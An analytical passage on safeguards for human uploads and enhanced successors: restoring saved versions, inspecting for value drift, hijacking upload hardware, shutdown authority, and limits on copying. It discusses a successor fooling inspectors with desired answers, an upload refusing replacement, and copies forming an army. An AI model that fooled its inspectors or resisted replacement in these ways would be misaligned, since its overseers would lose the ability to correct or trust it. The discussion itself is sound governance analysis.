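Unlike a biological person, an upload could guard against harmful changes by saving earlier versions of itself. If it became cruel, someone could stop it and start a saved version. This wouldn't undo anything the cruel version had done, and a powerful upload might refuse to be replaced. The changed upload might also have become a different person with a right to live, in which case replacing it would be killing it. Saved versions could also be stolen, and a thief could run one and force it to work.

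Independent checks could catch changes in values that a successor hid or failed to notice. But inspectors comparing an upload with the original person would need to know how similar the two must be. In a McGovern Institute article, a researcher named Brown says there is no scientific consensus on what counts as "good enough" for this kind of digital model. A clever successor might also give the answers the inspectors wanted. Regularly inspecting enhanced humans' motives would be hard to justify unless they wanted unusual power, because we don't demand this of naturally brilliant people.

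Wide access to modification guards against a small elite. It is realistic for a cheap drug, and perhaps for choosing embryos if governments pay for it, but not for uploads that cost $40,000 an hour. It also conflicts with choosing successors for their good character, because callous people would have access too. It does little for people like the brother, who don't want to be modified and would need legal protection whether or not they could afford the treatment.

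Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an attacker who takes over the computer running an upload and replaces the upload with a copy of someone loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the copy might pass for the victim. If many uploads used the same software, one flaw could kill thousands of them. Secure hardware would prevent much of this, but it would also make a dangerous upload harder to stop. If a court could order an upload's computer to shut down, a corrupt official or a hacker might be able to do the same. Requiring several independent authorities to agree would reduce that danger but slow the response to an emergency.

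Limits on copying uploads would make it harder for one person's copies to outvote everyone else or form an army. But the limits would fail if one powerful country refused to adopt them, or if owners could hide their copies. They would be easiest to enforce at first, when each upload needed a data centre full of chips and inspectors could look for the data centres. If engineers later found a way to run an upload on a laptop, inspectors would have to search people's homes.
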